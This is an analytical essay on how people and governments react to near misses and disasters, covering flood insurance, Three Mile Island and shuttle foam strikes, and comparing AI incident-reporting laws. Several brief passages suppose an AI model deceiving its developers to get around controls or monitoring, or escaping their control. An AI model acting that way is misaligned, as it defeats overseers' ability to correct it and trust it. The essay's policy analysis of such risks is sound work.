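Two observers can live through the same year, with the same near miss, and change their minds in opposite directions. One who records the year as a "near miss" becomes much more worried, at 72%, while one who records it as "no disaster" becomes very slightly less worried, at 49%. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but the second leaves out the near miss, which was the most informative fact of the year.

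The gap between the observers' estimates grows with time. After ten years without a disaster, an observer who records only whether disasters occur will put the probability of "fragile" at about 38%. If two of those years contained a near miss, an observer who also counts near misses will put it at about 78%.

The near miss is evidence both for and against the system being fragile. A close call is five times as likely in a fragile system as in a robust one. But a fragile system survives only half of its close calls, while a robust one survives 95%, so a close call is 1.9 times as likely to end safely in a robust system. Taken together, these figures make a near miss about 2.6 times as likely in a fragile system as in a robust one. People who feel reassured are responding to the escape and ignoring how much rarer close calls are in a robust system.

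People who find a near miss reassuring would be right if both kinds of system had close calls equally often. The near miss would then be evidence only of how well the defences coped, and the probability that the system is fragile would fall to about 34%. For example, a hospital that expects a certain number of infected visitors every winter has reason to be encouraged when none of them starts an outbreak. Reassurance is most dangerous when nobody knew that close calls could happen, which is often the case with a new technology.

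A near miss may also teach people nothing new about the danger. A paper from Washington University's Social Policy Institute on people who lived close to a tornado's path argues that a near miss gives no rational reason to reassess the danger, because tornadoes strike at random and everyone can look up what they cost. It attributes the reactions it found to salience, meaning that the danger had become easier to picture.

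### Near misses outside the laboratory

Hurricane Dorian provided a real-world test in 2019. Forecasters expected it to hit Florida's east coast, and it reached Category 5, the highest strength, before turning away. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas by phone between 29 August and 2 September, while the storm was approaching. They surveyed 255 of them again a few months later.

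The average score for worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Residents' concern about the consequences of a flood and their estimates of its likelihood and cost also fell, but those changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The drop in worry had a *p*-value of 0.017, so a drop at least that large would be unusual if nothing had really changed. However, it narrowly misses the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that some analysts would apply when testing four measures.

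The Dorian study is weak evidence that near misses reassure people. Its first survey took place during an emergency, and worry falls after any emergency, near miss or not. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* followed residents of Florida and Texas over several years. They put their chance of damage and injury from a tropical cyclone at 9.38% when no storm was active in those states and at 12.58–16.37% when one was. To isolate the effect of the near miss, de Wolf and colleagues would have needed a baseline from before Dorian formed, or a comparison group that it had not threatened. Only 12% of the people they contacted for the Dorian study agreed to the first interview, and those who did were older, richer and better educated than the coastal population. The study also measured feelings, so it cannot show whether anyone prepared less.

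Residents' general aversion to risk fell from 3.9 to 2.8 between the surveys, but in Dillon and Tinsley's later laboratory experiment it stayed stable and optimism changed instead. A real hurricane may affect people in ways that a written scenario does not.

Other field evidence points towards alarm. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that season, the wasted trip played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reports that about a quarter of agricultural students in Ireland had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of these students, depending on the hazard, reported a higher sense of risk. Students on dangerous farms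 would have more close calls and more reason to worry, so the close calls may not have caused the worry.

House prices are stronger evidence, because buyers and sellers have money at stake. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a 2005 study of Lee County, Florida, which Hurricane Andrew narrowly missed in 1992. Homes in the parts of the county most exposed to storms lost at least 19% of their value. Residents had seen what Andrew did to the other side of the state, and they reacted as Tinsley and colleagues' experiments would predict.

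Organisations also respond differently to different near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American airline data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines became safer after accidents and near misses. Its statistical model compared each airline mainly with its own record rather than with other airlines. Airlines improved after accidents, including accidents at other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents that gave no clear warning of it.

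The airline data are better evidence of what organisations do than the experiments are, because they measure safety rather than stated intentions. But an airline with an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year by luck alone, which can look like learning. The data also depend on which incidents airlines noticed and recorded. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's broad definition of an incident, which covers any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". Many such events are trivial, and an airline that ignores those has not failed to learn.

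### The foam strikes and the missile crisis

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles throughout the programme, and pieces had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier missions. The crew came home safely each time, and engineers and managers appear to have become less worried about foam.

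In October 2002, foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle *Atlantis* hit one of its booster rockets, and NASA did little to investigate. Three months later, foam from the same part of *Columbia*'s tank damaged that shuttle during launch, and it broke up on re-entry. A special commission then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to an article in strategy+business. The physical cause was much the same in both cases, and only the outcome differed. NASA had in effect recorded the earlier strikes as "no disaster". The commission found that the accident's organisational causes were "rooted in the Space Shuttle Program's history and culture" (quoted in *NASA Cultures*, 2006), so an individual manager's psychology was only part of the problem. Managers were also under pressure to keep to a launch schedule.

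Hindsight makes the foam strikes look like a clearer warning than they were. Tinsley writes that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses, but that does not mean most near misses precede disasters. Shuttle engineers had many other recurring faults to worry about, most of which never destroyed a shuttle.

The Cuban missile crisis alarmed both governments involved. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war over the next 13 days. Messages between them took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. In August, together with Britain, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in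 outer space and under water.

The hotline is better evidence than the test ban that the near miss caused preparation, because it fixed a fault that the crisis had exposed. Negotiations for the test ban had begun in 1958, and fear of radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to finish the negotiations.

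Several differences explain why the Cuban missile crisis led to treaties, while foam strikes on the space shuttle were recorded as a maintenance issue. Nuclear war would have endangered Kennedy and Khrushchev themselves, along with their families and much of the public. The foam threatened a crew of seven, and the people who decided whether to keep flying were on the ground. The crisis was also a single dramatic event, whereas foam fell so often that it came to seem normal. And people in 1962 could picture what a nuclear war would do because they knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

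Even so, not everyone took the crisis as a warning. Some American officials concluded that firmness works, and the Soviet Union built far more missiles so that it would never have to back down again. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy, later attributed the outcome to plain dumb luck. The leaders had been luckier than they knew. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped small charges to force up a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, objected. This became widely known only in 2002, so the incident played no part in the hotline or the test ban, though it may have been the nearest miss of the crisis.

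### Turning close calls into data

Waiting for leaders to be frightened is an unreliable way to learn from near misses. Aviation has a system for collecting reports of near misses, whether or not they frighten anyone.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning. A valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before the same kind of fault led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

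The American government responded to the TWA crash by founding the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes they see or make. NASA runs the system because aviation workers would be reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the reporter to clarify it, and remove anything that identifies the person. They warn the authorities about urgent hazards and put the anonymous version in a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person filed a report within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

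The design deals with several of the problems in the experiments. An event counts as a near miss because of what happened, even if the plane landed safely. People who never felt frightened still have a reason to file a report, because filing protects them. Airlines can also learn from each other's near misses. But voluntary reports are not a random sample. A rise in reports about a runway may mean that it has become more dangerous, or only that pilots have started talking about it, so analysts can use the reports to find hazards but not to measure how common those hazards are.

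It is harder to establish whether reporting near misses makes an industry safer. In a University of Nottingham thesis on patient safety, Woodier questions the assumption that near misses and serious accidents share the same causes. If they do not, a hospital could eliminate thousands of small errors without preventing the rare combination of faults that kills a patient. This objection is especially strong for AI, because fixing the mistakes chatbots make every day might do nothing to stop a model from deliberately evading its developers' controls.

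### What AI laws require companies to report

AI companies have reporting duties in some places, but lawmakers have written most of them around harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act lists four kinds of incident:

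- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materialises and does harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

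Only the last of these covers a near miss. Under this wording, a company whose model escapes its control for a day and hurts nobody doesn't have to report it unless the model also practised that kind of deception. The same applies to stolen weights that nobody has yet used to injure anyone. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face injured no one, so it would count only if it met the test for deception.

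New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed was much closer to aviation's approach. It covered events that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed, such as a model acting without a user's request. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's.

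In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes failures that could have led to one of these outcomes but did not. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. They are supposed to include data on related near misses when they report a serious incident, so the regulator learns of near misses mainly after one has occurred.

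None of these laws copies the arrangement that makes aviation reporting work, which protects people who admit harmless mistakes from punishment and has an independent body share the lessons with competitors. California's comes closest. It protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks from retaliation, exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and requires the state's emergency office to publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027. But if a model nearly caused a disaster without deceiving anyone, and an engineer stopped it because they happened to check the right log, the company could lawfully record no incident.

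## How a disaster turns into law, and why it often does not

Changing the law after a disaster takes more than alarm. People have to pay attention for long enough, roughly agree on what went wrong, and find a measure that fits. A coalition then has to pass the measure, and somebody has to enforce it. If each of these five steps had an independent 70% chance of success, only about 17% of disasters would lead to an enforced rule. In practice the steps affect one another, since a good proposal can attract a coalition, but any of them can still fail even after a disaster that alarms a whole country.

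### Attention and the proposals that wait for it

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a serious problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, they learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars produce smog, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving. Interest then declines, and the problem returns to the background. The agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm usually survive.

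This adds a time limit to the first step and helps explain it. Other news crowds a problem out, but people also lose interest because they realize what solving it would require. Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts a minority and the arrangements that cause it benefit many others. Everyday harms from AI probably fit that description, since far more people use AI than are harmed by it.

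Downs offered no data, but *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 changes to American federal agencies between 1933 and 1982, such as foundings, mergers and closures. In almost every policy area, activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the height of public concern. In five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before, which supports Downs's view that a burst of attention has lasting effects. The figure is shaky because the five areas include education, which by the paper's own count peaked in the last decade of the data, and leave out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was less active afterwards. A new agency also does not necessarily make anyone safer.

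Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, earthquakes led mainly to debate about reducing future damage, and hurricanes to debate about relief. Birkland attributes the difference to the broad, cohesive group of people already working on earthquakes, who could turn attention towards prevention.

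Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that organised groups argue over what an event means, with some trying to expand the issue and others trying to contain it. After an oil spill, the shipping company would rather discuss one captain's mistakes, while environmental groups want to discuss how the industry builds tankers. The side that wins this argument largely determines which laws will seem relevant.

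*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains John Kingdon's theory of the later steps. Kingdon pictured problems, proposed solutions and politics as three separate streams that occasionally meet in a policy window, a short period in which a measure that was politically impossible can pass. Drafting a measure takes far longer than attention to a problem lasts, so specialists usually circulate a proposal years before officials take up the problem, and critics force them to make it cheaper, more workable and more acceptable to politicians. Its supporters then wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Officials attend to a problem for longer when they know that a solution exists, so a finished proposal may keep a window open longer.

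Kingdon's theory is easy to fit to events afterwards. If a law passes, an analyst can say that a window opened, and if it fails, that the streams did not meet. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles that applied the theory between 2014 and 2022, and acknowledged complaints that researchers define its terms in different ways. The theory is more useful for advising people with a proposal than for forecasting whether a law will pass.

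### Three Mile Island, step by step

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at a nuclear reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also misread other instruments and cut the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and people nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would from a chest X-ray.

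The accident held the country's attention partly because officials contradicted one another, and few people could treat it as proof that the system worked. Two days after it began, a confused report about a radiation release led the governor to advise pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. Experts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, until others worked out that it could not.

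Agreement on the cause took seven months. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. The commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to keep the accident minor, and that the main failures were human. It blamed the operators, but also poor training, confusing procedures, badly designed control rooms and a complacent regulator. Critics of nuclear power could accept this because it officially faulted the industry and the NRC, and the industry could accept it because it could fix those faults without shutting its plants.

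Several of the remedies had been proposed or begun before the accident. In December 1978, three months earlier, a federal task force had recommended emergency planning zones of about 10 and 50 miles around each reactor. The NRC had also begun to station permanent inspectors at plants. After the accident it made the zones compulsory and put inspectors at every plant. Other measures were new, including better instruments for relief valves and an additional technical adviser on each shift.

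The NRC could order changes to plants under existing law, so most of these changes did not need a new coalition in Congress. Congress did pass an act in 1980 that tied new operating licences to emergency plans. More divisive ideas failed. The House of Representatives voted down a short halt to construction permits, and Carter rejected the Kemeny commission's proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

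The power companies made the largest change themselves. By December 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant. It also circulates reports of faults, which the industry had failed to do after the similar valve failure at Davis-Besse. The companies had a selfish reason to cooperate, since another accident at any plant could have led the government to close all of them. They were also mostly regional monopolies, so a company lost little by helping another run its reactors safely. AI companies also fear a rival's accident, but they compete for the same customers.

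Enforcement was the weakest step. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO took its complaints to the company's directors only after the shutdown, and the top executives left. INPO's private pressure worked best when a regulator could close the plant.

The reforms probably made reactors safer. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to one or fewer by the late 1990s, although some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because ageing designs had known faults and there was commercial pressure for reliable output. Critics argue that the new rules also made reactors slower and more expensive to build, so the country burned more coal. The case shows that regulation can follow an accident without mass death, but it had unusual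 advantages, including a regulator with strong powers and an industry small enough to organise itself within a year.

### What voters reward

Politicians are less likely to form a coalition for prevention if it wins them no votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for national swings. The president's party gained votes where federal disaster relief rose, about one additional vote for every $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

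Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year in the US. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1% increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million, and damage in the following cycle was about 0.105% lower. With average damage of $47 billion per cycle, the return on each dollar was

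(0.00105 × $47 billion) / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

That covers a single four-year cycle. Levees and drains last longer, so Healy and Malhotra added up the later savings, allowing for interest of 4% a year and wear of 6% a year, and estimated that each dollar spent saves about $15.

The estimate is imprecise. The reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the one-cycle figure, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably achieve less because governments tend to start with the most urgent work.

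They also found that when damage in a county rose, federal relief rose too, but federal preparedness spending there did not increase significantly. For ordinary disasters, then, the study found no support even for the modest claim that an event makes preparation more likely. It covered only federal money, so some counties may have prepared at their own expense.

Very prominent disasters may be different. In January 2005, experts described the flood risk in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August and made the danger seem real. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which would see little direct benefit.

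Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters "seem interested only in the cure". In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, when people were thinking less about COVID-19, gave similar results. Personal experience of a disaster did not predict support for prevention.

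Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters passed nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. One more defeat would have brought the pass rate for preparedness slightly below 75%. Campaigners had also timed some of the votes to follow a disaster.

The two studies are compatible. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas real voters see relief cheques but rarely hear about floods that were prevented. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not money for shared work such as clearing debris. Voters may want prevention but give politicians no credit for it because they do not notice it. If so, politicians who publicise prevention could gain more from it than the election data suggest.

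### Different laws after the same kind of event

A disaster can lead to laws that the victims' defenders oppose when people disagree about its cause. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) compared American states with and without mass shootings over about 25 years. Legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a shooting in their state. The number of new laws *loosening* gun restrictions roughly doubled in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, while shootings had no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled ones.

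Both parties explained the shootings with beliefs they already held. Many Democrats think such attacks happen because guns are too easy to get, while many Republicans think an armed bystander could have stopped the attacker, so the parties favor different bills. The shootings didn't change either party's views. They gave legislators an occasion to pass bills they already wanted, and Republican legislatures used it more.

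A state law can also fail after it passes if local police do not enforce it. More than 400 cities and towns in 20 states adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's account of the research.

This evidence weakens the hope that a frightening AI incident will lead to restrictions. If a model helped a foreign state attack a power grid, some politicians would call for limits on such models, while others would call for the country to build stronger ones faster.

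### How alarm produces the wrong law

Legislators who act in a hurry tend to fix the most visible feature of the last disaster. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with lifeboats for little more than half the people on board, and about 1,500 died. The public demanded boats for everyone. In March 1915 the United States passed the Seamen's Act, which imposed stricter lifeboat rules on passenger ships, including steamers on the Great Lakes. The manager of a Great Lakes line had warned Congress that the weight of the added lifeboats on the upper decks would make some of these shallow vessels capsize.

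In July 1915, the owners of the *Eastland*, a Chicago excursion steamer, added lifeboats and rafts before new lifeboat rules took effect. Three weeks later the ship rolled over while still tied to its dock, and 844 people died. The boats were not the only cause, since the ship had been unstable for years and had nearly capsized before. But George Hilton, who wrote a history of the disaster, concluded that their weight finally tipped it over. The lifeboat rule fixed a real fault of the *Titanic*, but it worsened a different danger on the *Eastland*, its instability.

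An alarmed government can also neglect other threats. Healy and Malhotra found that in the years before the 2000 election, the federal government spent $1.59 per person on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire services. By the 2004 election, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, this had fallen to $0.53. With fire-service grants included, most of them for terrorism, spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55. The government was spending more on preparedness overall but less on natural disasters the year before Hurricane Katrina.

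### Whether drafting in advance helps

Supporters of stricter AI rules often conclude from Kingdon's work that they should draft laws before an incident happens. A proposal prepared in advance should be less hasty, since critics have had time to find its faults. Explaining the danger beforehand should also prevent months of argument about what an incident meant. Some well-known disasters allow a rough test of this advice.

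| Event | Proposal ready beforehand | Agreement on the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | Yes: seamen's unions had campaigned for years | Broad, but narrowly about lifeboats | Seamen's Act, with stricter lifeboat rules |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partly: planning zones and resident inspectors | Broad, after an inquiry | New rules and an industry safety body |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Yes: Congress had debated spill laws for 14 years | Broad | Oil Pollution Act within 17 months |
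| Port Arthur shooting, Australia, 1996 | Yes: a national committee had proposed uniform gun laws in 1990 | Broad enough | National agreement within two weeks |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, United States, 2012 | Yes: background checks on more gun sales | Deeply divided | 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 needed |

The *Exxon Valdez* spill is the best case for preparing legislation before a disaster. In Birkland's account, anger over the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. Legislators had already worked out much of the law, and in 1986 they had created a fund for cleaning up spills without authorising anyone to spend from it. The spill made further delay embarrassing, but legislators didn't need it to learn what to do.

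In Australia, two mass shootings in Melbourne in 1987 led to the national committee and its recommendations, but not to uniform gun laws. Ministers agreed on uniform laws in 1996, 12 days after the Port Arthur shooting killed 35 people. The recommendations had been ready for six years, but they were only one of several things that had changed since 1987. The death toll was also much higher, and a new prime minister with a large majority was willing to confront gun owners in his own coalition.

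Sandy Hook shows that having a bill ready does not guarantee a law. The murder of 20 children and six adults put gun control at the centre of national politics, senators had a modest bill, and polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all buyers. The bill still failed because the Senate's rules let a minority block it. Even if better-organised advocates are in future "ready to promote specific policies" whenever shootings make news, as Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review they would be, they will still need enough votes to pass them.

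Reforms drafted before a disaster can be flawed, as those passed after the *Titanic* sank show. Kingdon observed that people often develop a solution for one problem and later attach it to another. The seamen's unions wanted better working conditions and more trained crew, and the sinking gave them a chance to win a long list of reforms. Despite years of preparation, Congress passed a lifeboat rule that suited ocean liners better than lake steamers, even though critics had already identified this fault.

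These few famous cases probably make the advice look better than it is. Historians can find an earlier proposal for almost any law that passed, but nobody keeps a comparable list of drafts that were ready when disaster struck and never became law. "Agreement on the cause" is also partly a judgement made in hindsight, and it may only mean that the measure had few powerful opponents.

Still, the cases suggest that a draft bill speeds up a response that already has enough support, but helps much less when people disagree about the cause. For AI, that is a reason to seek agreement before an incident on what could go wrong and what would count as evidence of it, as well as to draft a bill. It would also help to have a regulator that can act under existing law, as the NRC did when it ordered most of the changes after Three Mile Island. A regulator that already had the power to inspect AI developers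 and halt a dangerous system would depend far less on a policy window.

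## How long the lessons of a disaster last

A law or habit adopted after a disaster helps only if it lasts until the next danger arrives. Researchers have measured how long people stay prepared, mostly by studying floods. Floods are common and well recorded, and homeowners decide every year whether to insure against them.

### Flood insurance after a flood

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracked flood insurance in American communities before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. The data covered 10,841 communities, according to a London School of Economics blog post (2014). Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes floods, so homeowners need a separate policy, which they must renew each year. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for homes that have flooded, so if more people buy insurance after a flood, they have probably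 become more worried.

The statistical model was

ln(*y*) = Σ *β*(*s*) × *W*(*s*) + community effect + state-and-year effect + error

Here *y* is the number of policies per person, and *W*(*s*) is 1 if a flood hit the community *s* years earlier and 0 otherwise. The community effect removes permanent differences between communities, such as a riverside location, and the state-and-year effect removes anything that affected a whole state in a given year. The coefficient *β*(*s*) is then roughly the percentage by which insurance exceeds its level in the year before the flood.

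Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in a community showed no trend before a flood. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% higher a year later, then declined steadily until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. Even at its peak the increase was modest, about 18 extra policies in a town that had 200. When a second flood hit the same community, the number of policies rose and fell in the same way.

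Insurance purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Distance from the flood made no difference within a television market, and people reacted no more strongly when the flooded county had a history of floods like their own. They seem to have responded to the news coverage rather than to what they could learn from the flood about their own risk.

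Other studies found shorter effects. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) looked at places where insurance is voluntary. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2017) studied hurricanes and tropical storms in the Atlantic and Gulf states. *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024) compared neighbourhoods in New York after Hurricane Sandy flooded the city in 2012.

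| Study | Where | Rise in insurance a year later | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | Flooded communities across the United States | 9% | Nine years |
| Choi and colleagues | Places where insurance is voluntary | 7% | Gone after five years |
| Kousky | Atlantic and Gulf states | 7.2% | Gone by three years |
| Petkov and Ortega | New York's official flood zone | About 45% | Three years |
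| Petkov and Ortega | Within 250 metres of that zone | About 85% | At least nine years, when the data end |

Much of this insurance was compulsory. Americans who accept certain federal disaster grants must keep flood insurance for at least three years. After allowing for this rule, Kousky found that hurricanes raised voluntary purchases by only 1.5%. In New York's flood zone, between 50% and 70% of the extra policies were cheap ones for people receiving aid. When these policies ended after three years, owners could stay insured only by buying ordinary ones at much higher prices, and most let their cover lapse.

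Nobody just outside the flood zone had to buy insurance. About a third of the buildings there flooded, many probably for the first time, and residents bought policies and kept them. Petkov and Ortega argue that people inside the zone already knew about the danger, while those outside were surprised and permanently raised their estimate of the risk. This is plausible, but price could explain some of the difference, because homeowners outside the zone could buy cover for about $400 a year. The result also comes from one city and one exceptional storm.

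How long the effect lasts seems to vary a great deal from place to place. Contreras et al. looked for sudden changes in each American county's insurance record and concluded that memory may be considerably shorter and more uneven than earlier research suggested. The economist Rickard found highly persistent responses among people who learn about floods through their social networks. Four years after the shock, these people were about fourteen times as likely to have taken out insurance, which lapses if they stop paying, as to have raised their houses, which protects a home without any yearly decision.

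### Czech villages over nine centuries

Insurance records cover a few decades at most. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) covers a longer period by examining where people in the Czech lands founded 1,293 towns and villages. It focuses on seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. For each flood, it compares how high above the nearest river or stream people founded settlements in the 25 years before the flood, the first 25 years after it, and the next 25 years.

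Fanta and colleagues found that people built on higher ground in the first generation after a flood. The second generation built about as low as people had before the flood, and the third and fourth did the same. Monks and officials had recorded the floods in chronicles, but the researchers conclude that written records did not affect where ordinary people built once the witnesses had died.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Fanta and colleagues used the rest of the Czech lands as a comparison area, and settlements moved uphill even more there than near the Vltava. They reply that many of the floods probably struck that area too, but then the study has no unaffected group to compare with. They also checked 252 settlements against modern maps of flood zones. Overall, the share founded inside those zones did not differ significantly before and after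 floods, although a difference appeared in later centuries. By then the population had grown, and some founders may have built near rivers because the safer land was taken.

### Forgetting, newcomers or cost

A community may stop preparing for a disaster because people forget the last one, because newcomers who never saw it replace those who did, or because people remember it but decide that the precaution is not worth taking. Reminders would help people who forget, and a briefing on arrival would help newcomers, but neither would do much for someone who finds insurance too expensive.

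The best evidence that a disaster's lessons fade comes from surveying the same people over time, so that newcomers cannot explain the change. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* surveyed 2,774 residents of Florida and Texas up to five times between 2017 and 2022. Between the third survey, just after a major hurricane, and the fifth, in a quiet period, respondents' estimates of their own chance of damage or injury fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Some of the decline may have been reasonable, because people who took more precautions also came to feel safer, and precautions such as storm shutters do reduce the risk.

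Gallagher tested forgetting with a model of how a homeowner might estimate the yearly chance of a flood:

estimated chance = (*S* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*)

*S* is the number of floods in *n* years, and *a* and *b* represent what the homeowner believed at the start. In the version with forgetting, older years count for less. If a year's weight falls by 10% annually, a flood from ten years ago counts only 35% as much as one today. This version fitted the insurance data better, because homeowners reacted more strongly to a new flood, and the reaction faded faster, than if they had given equal weight to 50 years of records.

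The arrival of newcomers could also help explain why insurance declines after a flood. Gallagher modelled this by assuming that 5.5% of residents are replaced each year and that people count only the floods since they arrived. Under many starting assumptions, the model matched the data without any forgetting. Insurance also declined faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, a finding the American Economic Association (2016) emphasises in its summary. But counties with high and low migration showed no significant difference. At 5.5% a year, about 60% of the original residents would remain after nine years, so newcomers could erase the whole rise in insurance only if the people who stayed also became less worried with each year without a flood.

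*Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues, 2025) used about 550,000 Italian mortgages to test whether buyers pay less for homes at risk of flooding. The disastrous 2023 flood in Emilia-Romagna did not lower the price of nearby at-risk homes that stayed dry. Over the long run, though, at-risk homes sold for 3.5% less in that region and 4% less in Tuscany, two of the regions that flood most often. Older buyers got this discount but young buyers did not, which suggests that people learn from the floods of their own lifetime. The young buyers also had lower incomes and government-backed loans, so age may not be the only reason.

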